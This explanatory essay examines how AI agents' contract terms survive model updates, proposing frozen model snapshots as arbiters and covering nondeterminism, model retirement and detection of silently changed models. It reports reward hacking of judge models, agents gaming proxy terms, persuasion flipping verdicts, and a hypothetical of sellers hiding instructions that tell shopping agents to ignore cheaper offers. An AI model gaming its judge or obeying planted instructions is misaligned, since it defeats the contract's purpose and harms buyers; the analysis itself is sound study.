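A coarser term may also translate when a precise one does not. A reader's comment on Wentworth and Lorell's post *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gives the example of a cold bathroom, where the mirror fogs and people get goose pimples. Neither sign reveals the exact temperature, but if both appear at about the same temperature, either one reveals whether the room is colder than that. The post aims to prove that such a coarser quantity always exists when two observations reveal a shared latent only imprecisely. The original proof contained an error, and Wentworth and Lorell replaced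 it a year later.

Contract terms often belong to a hierarchy, as "hunting knife" falls under "weapon". *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* describes a theory by Sam Eisenstat that covers such hierarchies and includes natural latents as a special case. In the theory's ideal form, each concept in one model, taken together with the broader concepts above it, determines its counterpart in the other model. This requires that a single example be enough to identify every concept above it. A listing for a hunting knife probably reveals that the product is a knife and a weapon. A term like "dishonest seller" is riskier, because one listing doesn't reveal that a seller habitually misleads buyers.

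### When the new agent predicts different things

The translatability theorem covers only updates that redescribe the same world without changing what the agent expects to happen. Suppose the new version of a moderation agent has learned that a certain battery tends to catch fire, and so expects more injury reports from buyers of products that contain it. The old and new versions now disagree about the observations that underlie "dangerous product", so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the term can be translated.

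Other terms may be unaffected, because the two versions need to agree only about the observations each term depends on. They could disagree about battery fires and still predict the same relationship between a courier's delivery scan and a buyer's confirmation.

A small change in predictions can cause a large error in translation. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) studies models much like de Blanc's, with hidden states, inputs and outputs. For models whose state never holds more information about the future than the history of inputs and outputs does, it constructs pairs whose predictions differ by as little as one likes, yet any map from one to the other has an error of at least one half on a scale from 0 to 1. The two models in each pair behave alike except after a very rare sequence of events, when they behave completely differently.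 Disputes over a contract also tend to arise from unusual events, so two versions that agree on ordinary listings could still disagree about the case in dispute.

Cifuentes also proves a more favourable result for linear models, which represent their state as a vector and update it by matrix multiplication. For the simplest linear models of a process, the translation error grows at most in proportion to the change in predictions, provided that change is small enough. Cifuentes suspects that neural networks tend to learn linear models, but knows of no experiment that has found one inside a modern network.

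*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion for a class of models that includes common language models. Earlier work had shown that if two such models have identical output probabilities and sufficiently varied internal representations, those representations differ only by a linear transformation. Nielsen and colleagues prove that nearly identical probabilities do not guarantee similar representations under the usual measure of closeness. They also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, and found some that performed about equally well but had very different representations. As a remedy, they propose a stricter measure of closeness, based on the logarithms of the probabilities, which gives more weight to differences on unlikely answers. Translation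 in Cifuentes's models also becomes reliable if the predictions stay close after every possible history, however improbable.

Even where a translation exists, someone has to find it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents must do "the hard work of figuring out which words refer to natural latents". *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* describes a way to compute a natural latent in principle, by redrawing each variable at random given the values of the others. The method requires a model of how the variables depend on each other, which the parties to an agreement would rarely have for their agents.

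### Do different models converge on the same concepts?

Drafters would have less to worry about if capable models tended to arrive at the same concepts. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, neural networks' internal representations (the lists of numbers with which they encode each input) converge on a shared model of reality as the networks improve. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) cites striking evidence for this. Researchers have translated between the representations of different models using only the geometry of each, without any matching pairs of inputs.

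However, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that part of the apparent convergence is a statistical artefact. Larger models represent inputs as longer lists of numbers and have more layers to compare, and both raise similarity scores even between unrelated models. The researchers estimated how much similarity chance produces by shuffling the data so that the two models' inputs no longer matched. They then corrected the scores for 204 pairs of one language model and one image model.

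The correction cut the correlation between overall similarity and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. But the correlation with capability stayed at about 0.85 for a measure of whether two models pick the same nearest neighbours for each item. The more capable models agreed more often on which items are alike, but not on how far apart they are. If this also holds between versions of one model, an updated agent may still recognise that a new listing resembles a banned one, but a rule that bans anything above a fixed similarity score could end up banning different listings.

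*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) provides more direct evidence against shared judgement. The study ran 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems and divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average similarity between models' representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Pairs of models that gave different answers even had slightly more similar representations (0.951) than pairs that gave the same answer (0.906).

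Usama and Chang used one of the measures that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated, so the similarity levels they reported are unreliable. Untrained networks scored 0.864 on it, higher than the 0.612 for trained ones, which suggests that much of the similarity does not come from learned concepts. The inflation is less likely to explain the fall from one stage to the next, because that fall occurs within the same models. Neither study focused on successive versions of one model, which probably have more in common than models from different developers. Still, similar representations are weak evidence that two agents will give the same verdicts, so the parties would learn more by comparing the verdicts.

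### Choosing between observable and evaluative terms

An *observable* term depends on a fact that each of several records would show, such as whether a parcel arrived. An *evaluative* term, such as "harmful" or "reasonable effort", requires a judgement about the facts.

"Harmful" probably fails both of Wentworth and Lorell's conditions. It isn't redundant, because a fake countdown clock can make a lamp's listing harmful without appearing in the photo or in a buyer's complaint. It doesn't mediate, because someone who knows that a listing is harmful can still use its photo to predict its title. "Reasonable effort" has similar problems. A log shows what an agent did, but whether the agent should have done more depends on what information it had and what the alternatives would have required.

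The table applies the redundancy test to these and some other terms that the marketplace and the moderation agent might use.

| Term | Records that could each settle it | What the term can miss |
|---|---|---|
| "Parcel delivered" | Courier's scan, buyer's confirmation | A broken or incorrect item inside |
| "Product under official recall" | Regulator's register, manufacturer's notice | Dangerous goods that nobody has recalled yet |
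| "Removed within 24 hours" | Marketplace's page history, an outside archive | Harm to buyers during those 24 hours |
| "Harmful listing" | None | Little, because it states the purpose directly |
| "Reasonable effort" | None | Little, for the same reason |

Where possible, a drafter should tie payments and penalties to observable terms. These differ from the checklists that Yu and colleagues tested, where the model still had to judge every item. The records should also come from different parties. If the moderation agent wrote both logs of a removal, they would match even if the removal had never happened.

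A stable term may miss the purpose of the agreement. Suppose 600 listings a month endanger or mislead buyers, and 150 of them are for recalled products. If the parties replace "harmful listing" with "listing for a product under official recall", the old and new versions of the agent should agree on almost every case. But the agreement would not cover the other 450 bad listings, including the one for the lamp with the fake countdown clock.

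An agent can also game a measurable substitute. De Blanc considered avoiding ontological crises by defining an agent's goal in terms of its inputs, such as a reward signal, since these stay the same when its concepts change. De Blanc rejected this because the signal is "only a proxy" for the changes in the world that the builders want, and the agent may learn to manipulate whatever produces it. In the marketplace, an agent that has to remove only recalled products could identify them by exact model number and ignore a seller who relists the same heater under a new number.

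An agreement can combine the two kinds of term. The marketplace could apply the penalty of 50 to recalled products and keep a broader duty to remove "harmful" listings, with no automatic penalty. A person or model would still have to decide what the broader duty covers.

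## Can a frozen copy of a model serve as the agreed interpreter?

The parties can name a frozen copy of a model to interpret what a broad duty to remove "harmful" listings covers. Their own agents can then change as often as the developers like. An updated moderation agent could sort listings by new concepts, but whether it owes a penalty would still depend on the frozen copy's verdict. Naming one version rules out changes like those between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in the Lemon disputes.

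### What the parties fix at signing

*RFC: Procedure Manifests* (2026) describes one way to do this in detail. A developer with the username adpoe posted the draft on Ethereum Magicians, a forum about the Ethereum blockchain, and other users looked for flaws in it. A *procedure manifest* is a file that the parties agree on at signing, and it fixes everything needed to decide a later dispute. adpoe compares it to a procedure in Roman law, in which a magistrate wrote down the question, a private judge whom both sides accepted, a cap on damages and a default. The draft is a sketch, and nobody in the thread reports deciding a real dispute under it.

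For the marketplace and the moderation agent, a simple manifest might look like this.

| What the parties fix | Their choice |
|---|---|
| Question | Was this listing "harmful"? |
| Weights | One exact version of one model |
| Prompt | The full text, including the definition of "harmful" |
| Evidence | The listing's text and photos, in a set order |
| Decoding settings | Temperature 0 |
| Number of runs | Five |
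| Combining rule | The majority verdict decides |
| Default when undecided | The listing counts as harmless |
| Remedy | 50 for each harmful listing left up after 24 hours |

The agreement has to specify the exact prompt. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to choose the better of two answers. Rewording the prompt without altering its meaning changed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested. One of the models also favoured whichever answer came first on 21 of 29 questions, so the order of the evidence matters too.

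*Temperature* controls how randomly a model chooses each word. At zero, the model always picks the most likely word. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites tests in which repeated runs gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 1, Yagubyan's models needed an average of 11 runs for the majority verdict to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of 50 runs, and 15 on the most variable questions. A judge at temperature 0 may need fewer, but the parties should test whether five runs are enough before they sign.

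The evidence format can determine the outcome of a case by itself. If the manifest converts each page to plain text to save money, the animated fake countdown clock on the lamp's page disappears, and the snapshot classifies the listing as harmless every time. A forum user called chugarchugarr warned that a judge can give perfectly repeatable answers about badly converted evidence. A revision of the draft, dated 14 September 2026, therefore requires the parties to commit to a conversion method and keep the original evidence.

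### Recording the choice and running a dispute

The draft embeds the manifest in a *smart contract*, a program on a blockchain that can hold the parties' money and release it under set conditions. Before the parties sign, a checking program tests the manifest against 15 rules in the revised version. One rule rejects any manifest that leaves a model to judge a requirement without an agreed prompt. Parties whose manifest fails cannot use the procedure, and they learn this before a dispute arises. *Agent Contestability Bindings* (2026), a proposal to the IETF, the internet's main standards body, would instead attach a record to each authorisation an agent receives. The record would name the forum, procedure and time limits for contesting the authorisation.

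When the marketplace claims a penalty, it submits the listing in the agreed format. The snapshot judges the listing five times, and a program reads the verdict from the last line of each answer. An answer in the wrong format counts as undecided. The program then combines the verdicts, applies the default if they don't decide the claim, and pays out.

After the month-five update, the moderation agent leaves up 400 listings that the marketplace's agent classes as harmful. If the agreement names no interpreter, the penalties are 20,000 a month by the marketplace agent's classification and zero by the moderation agent's. If the agreement names the snapshot as interpreter, and the snapshot classes 300 of the 400 as harmful, the penalties are 15,000 a month, regardless of how either agent's current version classes the listings.

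Either party can run the snapshot privately before a dispute, so the moderation agent could check doubtful listings in advance, remove those 300 and avoid the penalties. But the manifest doesn't help with the other 400 contested listings, which the moderation agent removes and the marketplace's agent classes as harmless. The agreement sets no penalty for removing too much, so nobody can use the snapshot to challenge those removals.

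*How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, an essay by the political economist Andrew Hall, proposes something similar for prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. It was published by a16z crypto, a venture capital firm that invests in blockchain companies. Whoever creates a contract would commit an exact model version and prompt to the blockchain. Traders could inspect both, along with the news sources the model may consult, and decline to trade if they disliked them.

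Hall concedes that the model will make mistakes, but argues that traders can allow for its known tendencies in the price, so being predictable matters more than being right. The marketplace could likewise accept a somewhat lenient snapshot in return for a lower monthly fee. This argument depends on the snapshot giving the same verdict each time and the rules turning that verdict into the same payment.

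### The same outputs, opposite payments

The first version of the Procedure Manifests draft failed on the second point. In its example, which covered the delivery of a website, three models judged each of five requirements five times. Each run returned a pass or a fail and a confidence score from 0 to 1. If the confidence for a requirement fell below 0.7, a default in the buyer's favour applied. The requirements were worth 25, 20, 25, 20 and 10 points, and the seller needed 80 of the 100 points to be paid.

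chugarchugarr invented a set of outputs and held them fixed. On the first requirement, the second model passed the website in every run and the third failed it in every run, all with confidence 0.99. The first model's runs were as follows.

| Run | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | 0.99 |
| 2 | Pass | 0.99 |
| 3 | Pass | 0.69 |
| 4 | Fail | 0.69 |
| 5 | Fail | 0.69 |

The first model passes the website by three runs to two, but the draft did not specify how to combine its five confidence scores. Two programs could therefore both follow the manifest and reach opposite payment decisions from the same model answers. If a program uses the mean, 0.81, the confidence is above the threshold, so the pass stands, the panel passes the requirement by two to one, and the seller scores 100 and gets paid. If it uses the median, 0.69, the confidence is below the threshold, so the default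 applies, the seller loses the requirement's 25 points, and the score of 75 leads to a refund.

adpoe accepted the counterexample and removed confidence scores from the decision. The revised draft also comes with a test that feeds fixed outputs through the rules to check that they always produce the same remedy. This closes the gap between outputs and payment, but the outputs themselves can still vary.

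### Why a frozen model can change its answer

A model at temperature 0 can give different answers to the same prompt because computers round numbers as they add them, and the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 1,000, 4 and 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because rounding removes each 4. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

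Researchers had documented the problem and suggested rounding and varying server load as possible causes. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explained how the two combine. A server processes requests from many customers in a *batch*, and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides up its additions. The resulting rounding differences are tiny, but if two candidate words are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may then differ.

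Horace He and colleagues asked one model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words). Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The researchers rewrote the routines that add numbers so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were then identical.

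In a separate speed test, the new routines raised the time to answer 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 after some optimisation. The optimised version handled about 38% fewer requests per second than the original. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the developers of SGLang, a popular serving program, later cut the overhead to about 34%. However, *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found that a single request needing repeatable output could slow a batch of 11 by 56%. The paper proposes generating text at full speed, then recomputing it in blocks of fixed size and redoing any part that doesn't match. The overhead then grows only with the share of requests that need repeatable output. This suits arbitration because disputes would be a small part of a server's traffic.

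The parties also need to freeze the serving software. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent requests one at a time, so that batches could not vary, and still found that answers differed because of caching, in which a server reuses its earlier work on the same text. It also cites a study in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the serving software changed. Customers of a hosted model usually can't control this software, but parties who run an open-weight model themselves can.

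### How often the verdict changes

One practitioner in the *RFC* thread used a pinned model at temperature 0 to decide whether work met a delivery contract. About 4% of verdicts changed on a rerun. The changed verdicts were the borderline cases, which the practitioner called "the only population that ever reaches a dispute anyway". This is an anecdote without published data.

Controlled tests have found similar rates. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four models compare pairs of answers to the same prompts, running each model ten times on Google's cloud service with the version fixed and the temperature at 0. On one standard set of prompts, two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed on 4.9% of comparisons on average. They disagreed about 40% of the time on the comparisons where the model's choice ever changed, so the changes were concentrated in a small group of cases, as the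 practitioner had found. Across models and sets of prompts, the rate ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7%. Ayyagari did not isolate the cause.

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study by researchers at Meta, covered tasks closer to moderation, including judging whether text was unsafe or toxic. Nine models changed 2% to 9% of their verdicts when the researchers repeated a prompt, added a random string to it or reversed the order of two arguments. The researchers had chosen cases where models were likely to be uncertain, so the rate over all listings would probably be lower.

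Hard legal cases produced much more variation in an older test. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked three models who should win each of 500 US appeal cases on which the judges had split, repeating each question 20 times per model. At temperature 0, the answer changed at least once in 10.6% of cases for Claude 3.5, 43.0% for GPT-4o and 50.4% for Gemini 1.5. A legal expert who reviewed pairs of conflicting answers found no unsound analysis, and the models had weighed the same arguments differently between runs.

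### Letting a split vote trigger a default

The practitioner suggested using this instability as a signal that a case is undecided. If the runs split by more than an agreed amount, the default applies. The revised draft adopts a strict form of this rule, in which the parties set how many of a model's runs may differ from the majority and, if they use several models, all of them must agree. A model's own confidence is a poor substitute for a vote, since the practitioner had seen confidence scores of 0.9 on verdicts that changed in the next run. In *Jagged Judges*, the size of the majority among several models was the best inexpensive predictor of which verdicts were unstable.

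The default determines which party loses out when the snapshot's runs are not unanimous. In the marketplace, suppose the five runs disagree on 40 of the 400 disputed listings, and the snapshot finds 280 of the rest harmful and 80 harmless. Penalties are 14,000 a month if undecided listings count as harmless and 16,000 if they count as harmful. The difference of 2,000 a month is a fifth of the moderation fee, and adpoe advises parties to negotiate the default "with the same care as price".

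The result still depends partly on chance under a split-vote rule. The table shows how likely a listing is to count as harmful under three rules, assuming the default is "harmless" and the runs are independent.

| Chance that one run finds it harmful | Majority of five | At least four of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 19% | 3% |
| 70% | 84% | 53% | 17% |
| 90% | 99% | 92% | 59% |

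When the rule requires four of five runs to find a listing harmful, a listing that the snapshot finds harmful in 70% of runs has an almost even chance of a penalty. The stricter rule makes the outcome more predictable for listings near 50%, but less predictable for those the snapshot usually finds harmful.

Variation also lets a dishonest party select its evidence. Another forum user, SergeevDmitry, asked what would stop someone from running the judge 20 times and submitting the five most favourable results. Suppose the snapshot returns "harmful" for a listing in 30% of runs. A marketplace that ran it five times and submitted every result would get five "harmful" verdicts about once in 400 attempts. If it ran the snapshot 20 times, it would have a 76% chance of getting at least five "harmful" verdicts to submit.

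chugarchugarr proposed giving each run an identifier before it starts, computed from the manifest, the dispute and the run's number. A completed verdict would use up the identifier. The company hosting the model would have to refuse a second run under the same identifier, and would also have to confirm any failed run. Otherwise the marketplace could hide an unfavourable verdict and blame a server timeout.

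If the parties run the snapshot on fully repeatable software, every run gives the same answer, as adpoe pointed out, so no party can pick a favorable answer from several runs. But repeating the run also can't show whether a case is close. The parties could solve both problems by fixing five prompts at signing that differ only in a meaningless random string, like those used in *Jagged Judges*. The verdicts could still split on a close case, and anyone who repeated the procedure would get the same split.

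### Gaming a known interpreter

A party that knows exactly which model will judge its work can tailor the work to that model. This is partly intended, because an acceptance test works best when the supplier knows what it must pass. But work can satisfy the judge without satisfying the intent of the contract, a danger chugarchugarr raised in the thread. A moderation agent controls the work that the snapshot will judge, whereas Hall's traders mostly bet on events they don't control.

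Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the extent of this problem by training a small model to answer medical and science questions. They rewarded it whenever a judge model decided that an answer met a criterion on a checklist. At regular intervals, three stronger models from different developers checked the criteria that the judge had newly credited. With a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, the share that all three rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% on the medical questions and from 63% to 75% on the science questions. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

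Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion or merely addressed the right general topic, and they credited claims that the answers never made. In the marketplace, the moderation agent's developer could train a new version of the agent against the snapshot until the agent removed only what the snapshot would flag. If the snapshot recognised a fake countdown only when the page also said "offer ends", the agent would learn to leave up all other fake countdowns. Freezing the snapshot makes this worse over time because its mistakes are never corrected.

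The parties can make gaming harder by replacing the single frozen model with a panel of frozen models from different developers. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study, different models tended to waver on different cases, so a panel should cancel out some of the variation between runs. A panel helps less with errors the models share. The models agreed with each other on 70% to 79% of verdicts but with the courts on only 46% to 54%, possibly because they had learned from similar material. The summaries they read may also have favoured one side. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel exposed many of the weak judge's errors, but they never trained a model against the panel, so their results don't show how well it would resist gaming by agents that know which models are on it.

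Panels also leave more cases undecided if every member has to agree. Ayyagari tested 15 expected rankings, each between two models. Twelve held up in every run of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only eight held up with every judge that assessed them. In the marketplace, requiring a unanimous panel would send more listings to the default, which would benefit whichever party the default favours.

A panel cannot fix a bad checklist. Even after training with the stronger judge, models that used the checklist preferred the trained model's answers, while models that judged overall quality without it preferred the answers from before training. The trained answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. A manifest that defined "harmful" listings by naming specific tricks could have the same flaw, because sellers could switch to other tricks.

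Parties can also try to influence a judge by arguing with it. In *Jagged Judges*, models changed 25% to 71% of their verdicts under scripted objections, and 62% to 91% when another model tried to persuade them. The changes were almost always for the worse. A manifest should therefore let each side submit its evidence once and allow neither to reply to the verdict.

### Cases the frozen model never foresaw

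A snapshot may have no concept for something that appears after its training. Suppose in month nine some sellers start hiding text in their listings that tells buyers' shopping agents to ignore cheaper offers. If the snapshot predates the practice, it might treat the text as stray formatting and classify the listings as harmless in all five runs. A split-vote rule would not help because the runs agree, nor would a panel whose members all date from the same period.

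Freezing the interpreter also does not settle questions that the parties left open. Hall describes a prediction market on Venezuela's presidential election, in which more than $6 million changed hands. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. Traders could not agree whether official information or credible news reports should decide the outcome. In another market, worth more than $200 million, traders argued over whether Ukraine's President Zelensky had worn a "suit". A frozen model would have produced an answer in both cases, but based on a choice the traders had never made.

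The parties can add a duty to refer new kinds of cases to a person or to an interpreter with more recent knowledge. ADRP, a draft protocol submitted to the IETF for disputes between agents, divides disputes in a similar way. Code settles disputes that depend only on the signed record of what an agent did. Disputes about whether the action satisfied the user's intent are judged against criteria the parties agreed on in advance, with arbitration as a further step.

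The snapshot may not recognise a new kind of case. chugarchugarr suggested that a manifest define the scope of the snapshot's authority, and that any case outside that scope count as undecided even if the snapshot gives a verdict. The marketplace's manifest could list the types of goods and selling tactics that the parties had considered when they signed. Either party could then request a referral by showing that a listing involved something not in the manifest.

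A party facing a penalty would have a reason to claim that every listing is new, so the agreement could make whoever files a failed request pay for it. The agreement should also apply each ruling to all listings of the same kind. If an arbitrator charges 500 per ruling and sellers post 30 listings with hidden instructions each month, referring each listing separately would cost 15,000 a month to settle 1,500 in penalties. A single ruling for the whole group would cost 500 once.

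## How long can a frozen model be kept available, and how can the parties check it?

A pinned snapshot can settle disputes only while somebody keeps it running. Developers often retire the models they host within one to two years, and a host can change a model without changing its name. An agreement that relies on a snapshot has to deal with both problems.

### Retirement schedules

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model. The minimum is three months for image models and specialised variants, such as its Codex coding models, and preview models may get only about two weeks. OpenAI can shorten any of these periods for safety or compliance reasons. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. It also gives each active model an earliest retirement date, which for Claude Opus 5.5 is 22 September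 2027, a year after its release.

The table shows how long some snapshots last, counted from the date in the snapshot's name and rounded to the nearest month.

| Snapshot | Shutdown date | Lifetime | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 14 January 2027 | 29 months | 3 months |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 14 January 2027 | 21 months | 3 months |
| gpt-5-2025-08-07 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months | 6 months |
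| claude-opus-4-1-20250805 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months | 2 months |
| claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months | 2 months |
| claude-opus-4-5-20251101 | 22 January 2027 | 15 months | 2 months |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got half the notice OpenAI promises for generally available models. Neither resembles the specialised variants OpenAI gives as examples, and its schedule lists no safety or compliance reason for the shorter period. The parties to an agreement should therefore treat a developer's notice period as an intention, unless a contract with the developer guarantees it.

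Suppose the marketplace and the moderation agent sign a two-year agreement that names a snapshot already four months old. If the snapshot lasts 14 months from its release, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, it becomes unavailable after month ten of the agreement, leaving no interpreter for the remaining 14 months.

The shutdown date also depends on where the parties use the model. OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT in February 2026, eleven months before their shutdown for developers. Amazon and Google set their own dates for the Claude models they operate. According to a forum answer on Microsoft Learn, one model on Microsoft's cloud was due to be retired on 31 March 2026 for standard deployments and on 1 October for other deployment types. The agreement should therefore name the platform as well as the snapshot.

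A provider can remove a setting while the model is still available. The sample manifest for the marketplace specifies a temperature of 0, but Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026. Older versions reject any non-default temperature for Claude 4.7 and later models. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature either. Parties who use one of these models as their interpreter can't set the temperature, so they depend more on repeated runs and a split-vote rule.

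### Stored weights and working models

Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. This prevents permanent loss, but a stored model can decide a dispute only if someone loads its weights onto suitable chips with compatible software and accepts requests. Anthropic retires models because the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in proportion to the number served. The promise gives customers no right to obtain the weights or to have Anthropic run them.

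Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but, as an exception, kept it available. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users of its chat service can still use the model, and developers can request access. Anthropic intends to grant these requests liberally but has not committed to do the same for other models.

### Ways to keep a snapshot running

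The most dependable way to keep a frozen model available is to choose an open-weight model and have each party keep a copy of the weights, prompt and serving software. The developer then cannot take the model away, though the parties must maintain software and hardware that can run it. To confirm that their copies of the weights match, each party computes a *hash*, a short code that in practice changes if anyone alters the file, and they write it into the agreement.

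Running such a model need not cost much. The marketplace disputes 400 listings a month, and five runs on each make 2,000 runs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) monitored a set of low-cost hosted models whose prices averaged $0.38 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written. At those prices, if each run reads 2,000 tokens and writes 300, a month of verdicts would cost about $2.24, not counting photos.

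The parties could also rent a chip and run the model themselves. If a suitable chip costs 2 an hour, renting it all month costs about 1,460, but renting it for one day a month to settle disputes costs 48. One day a month is enough because penalties can wait a few weeks. If an agreement required a verdict before each payment, the parties would have to keep the model running.

For a closed model, the parties depend on the developer to keep it available. OpenAI offers dedicated capacity after a shutdown date "in some cases", but publishes no price and refers customers to its sales team. This capacity is reserved hardware, so the parties would probably pay for it even in months without a dispute. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions along with the model they are based on, so the parties can't keep a judge available longer by fine-tuning it on OpenAI's service.

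A third possibility is escrow, in which a neutral company would hold the weights and software and run the model if the developer stopped. This could let the parties use a closed model without seeing its weights. But the developer would have to hand over its most valuable asset to help settle small disputes, and neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's published retirement policy offers escrow. For an open-weight model, escrow is simpler and mainly protects against one party losing or altering its copy.

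### Changes behind an unchanged name

Some model names are aliases that a developer regularly points at newer models. OpenAI updated the one called chat-latest in June, August and October 2026, according to its changelog. A more specific name is safer but doesn't rule out every change. On 25 September, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made them worse at understanding images. It advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. The marketplace's evidence includes photos, so a fix like this could change verdicts without any retraining.

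Some changes are accidents that even the provider misses. Chauvin and colleagues cite faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that degraded Claude's responses for weeks before anyone detected them. At the peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

### Log probability tracking

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cheap test for such changes. Before a model picks a token, it calculates a probability for every possible token. Some services return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, called *log probabilities*, along with the text. These can reveal a change even when the text stays the same. For example, two versions might both answer "yes", one with a probability of 0.9 and the other with 0.6.

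The test sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and repeats this several times. The parties do this once at signing and again whenever they want to check the model. They then calculate

S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here n is the number of different tokens that appear in either set of responses, aᵢ is the average log probability of token i at signing, and bᵢ is its average now. Suppose there are two tokens, and one's average has gone from −0.5 to −0.7 and the other's from −1.2 to −1.0. Each has moved by 0.2, so S is 0.2.

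Log probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the model stays the same, so the parties need to know whether 0.2 is unusual. In a *permutation test*, a program mixes the old and new responses, splits them at random into two groups of the original size, recalculates S, and repeats this many times. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits give a value of 0.2 or more, chance is unlikely to explain the result, and the parties can conclude that something has changed.

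Chauvin and colleagues compared this test with two others on 290 altered copies of five small models. One of the others gives the model 100 algebra questions and compares its accuracy. The other, *model equality testing*, compares longer samples of text from 25 prompts. The costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Test | Chance of scoring a changed model above an unchanged one | Yearly cost |
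|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 91.5% | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 87.8% | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 67.0% | $146 |

The researchers then monitored 189 live services from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. That is 0.86 per service per year, so a snapshot used for 14 months would go through one on average. They found none on the 19 services run by OpenAI. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37, so open weights protect the parties only if the host runs them unaltered.

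No provider confirmed a change. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The researchers had set a high threshold for detection, so the true number of changes may be larger. The test also can't distinguish new weights from new chips or software, and a change in log probabilities may not alter any verdict. If the test detects a change, the parties should rerun old disputes to see whether the verdicts have changed.

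### When the service returns only text

Only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. OpenAI does not provide them for GPT-6 Astra.

Chauvin and colleagues (2026) avoid this requirement by using short prompts whose answers vary between runs even at temperature 0. The answers vary because two tokens are almost exactly tied. A tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, so only one of them then appears. To find such prompts, they sent random inputs three times each and kept those that produced more than one answer. They recorded 50 answers to each of five prompts, then needed only three new answers per prompt to check for a change.

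On altered copies of small models, this test was about as accurate as log probability tracking, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. Over 23 days, it found lasting changes on 8 of 53 live services. In one case, according to the provider's changelog, Together AI had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B. An agent that requested the old model would still have received answers, whereas a request to a retired Claude model returns an error.

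The test works best at the lowest temperature, which cannot be set on GPT-6 Astra or the newest Claude models. Neither of the cheap tests works as designed on these models.

### Hosts that recognise a test

A host that wants to hide a substitution can look for test queries and send only those to the genuine model. A test query that is just the letter "x", sent every hour, is easy to spot. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but argue that a provider caught cheating would suffer more than one that had only failed to announce an update. That argument is weaker if the host has a stake in the verdicts, as the moderation agent's developer would if it ran the snapshot itself.

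*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods for checking which model a dishonest host is running. A host can save money by *quantising* a model, which means storing its weights with less precision. Classifiers trained to distinguish the text of quantised and original models were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Asking a model what it is rarely revealed more than its family and developer. When the host answered only 20% of requests with the quantised model, model equality testing detected the substitution no more often than its false-alarm rate of about 5%.

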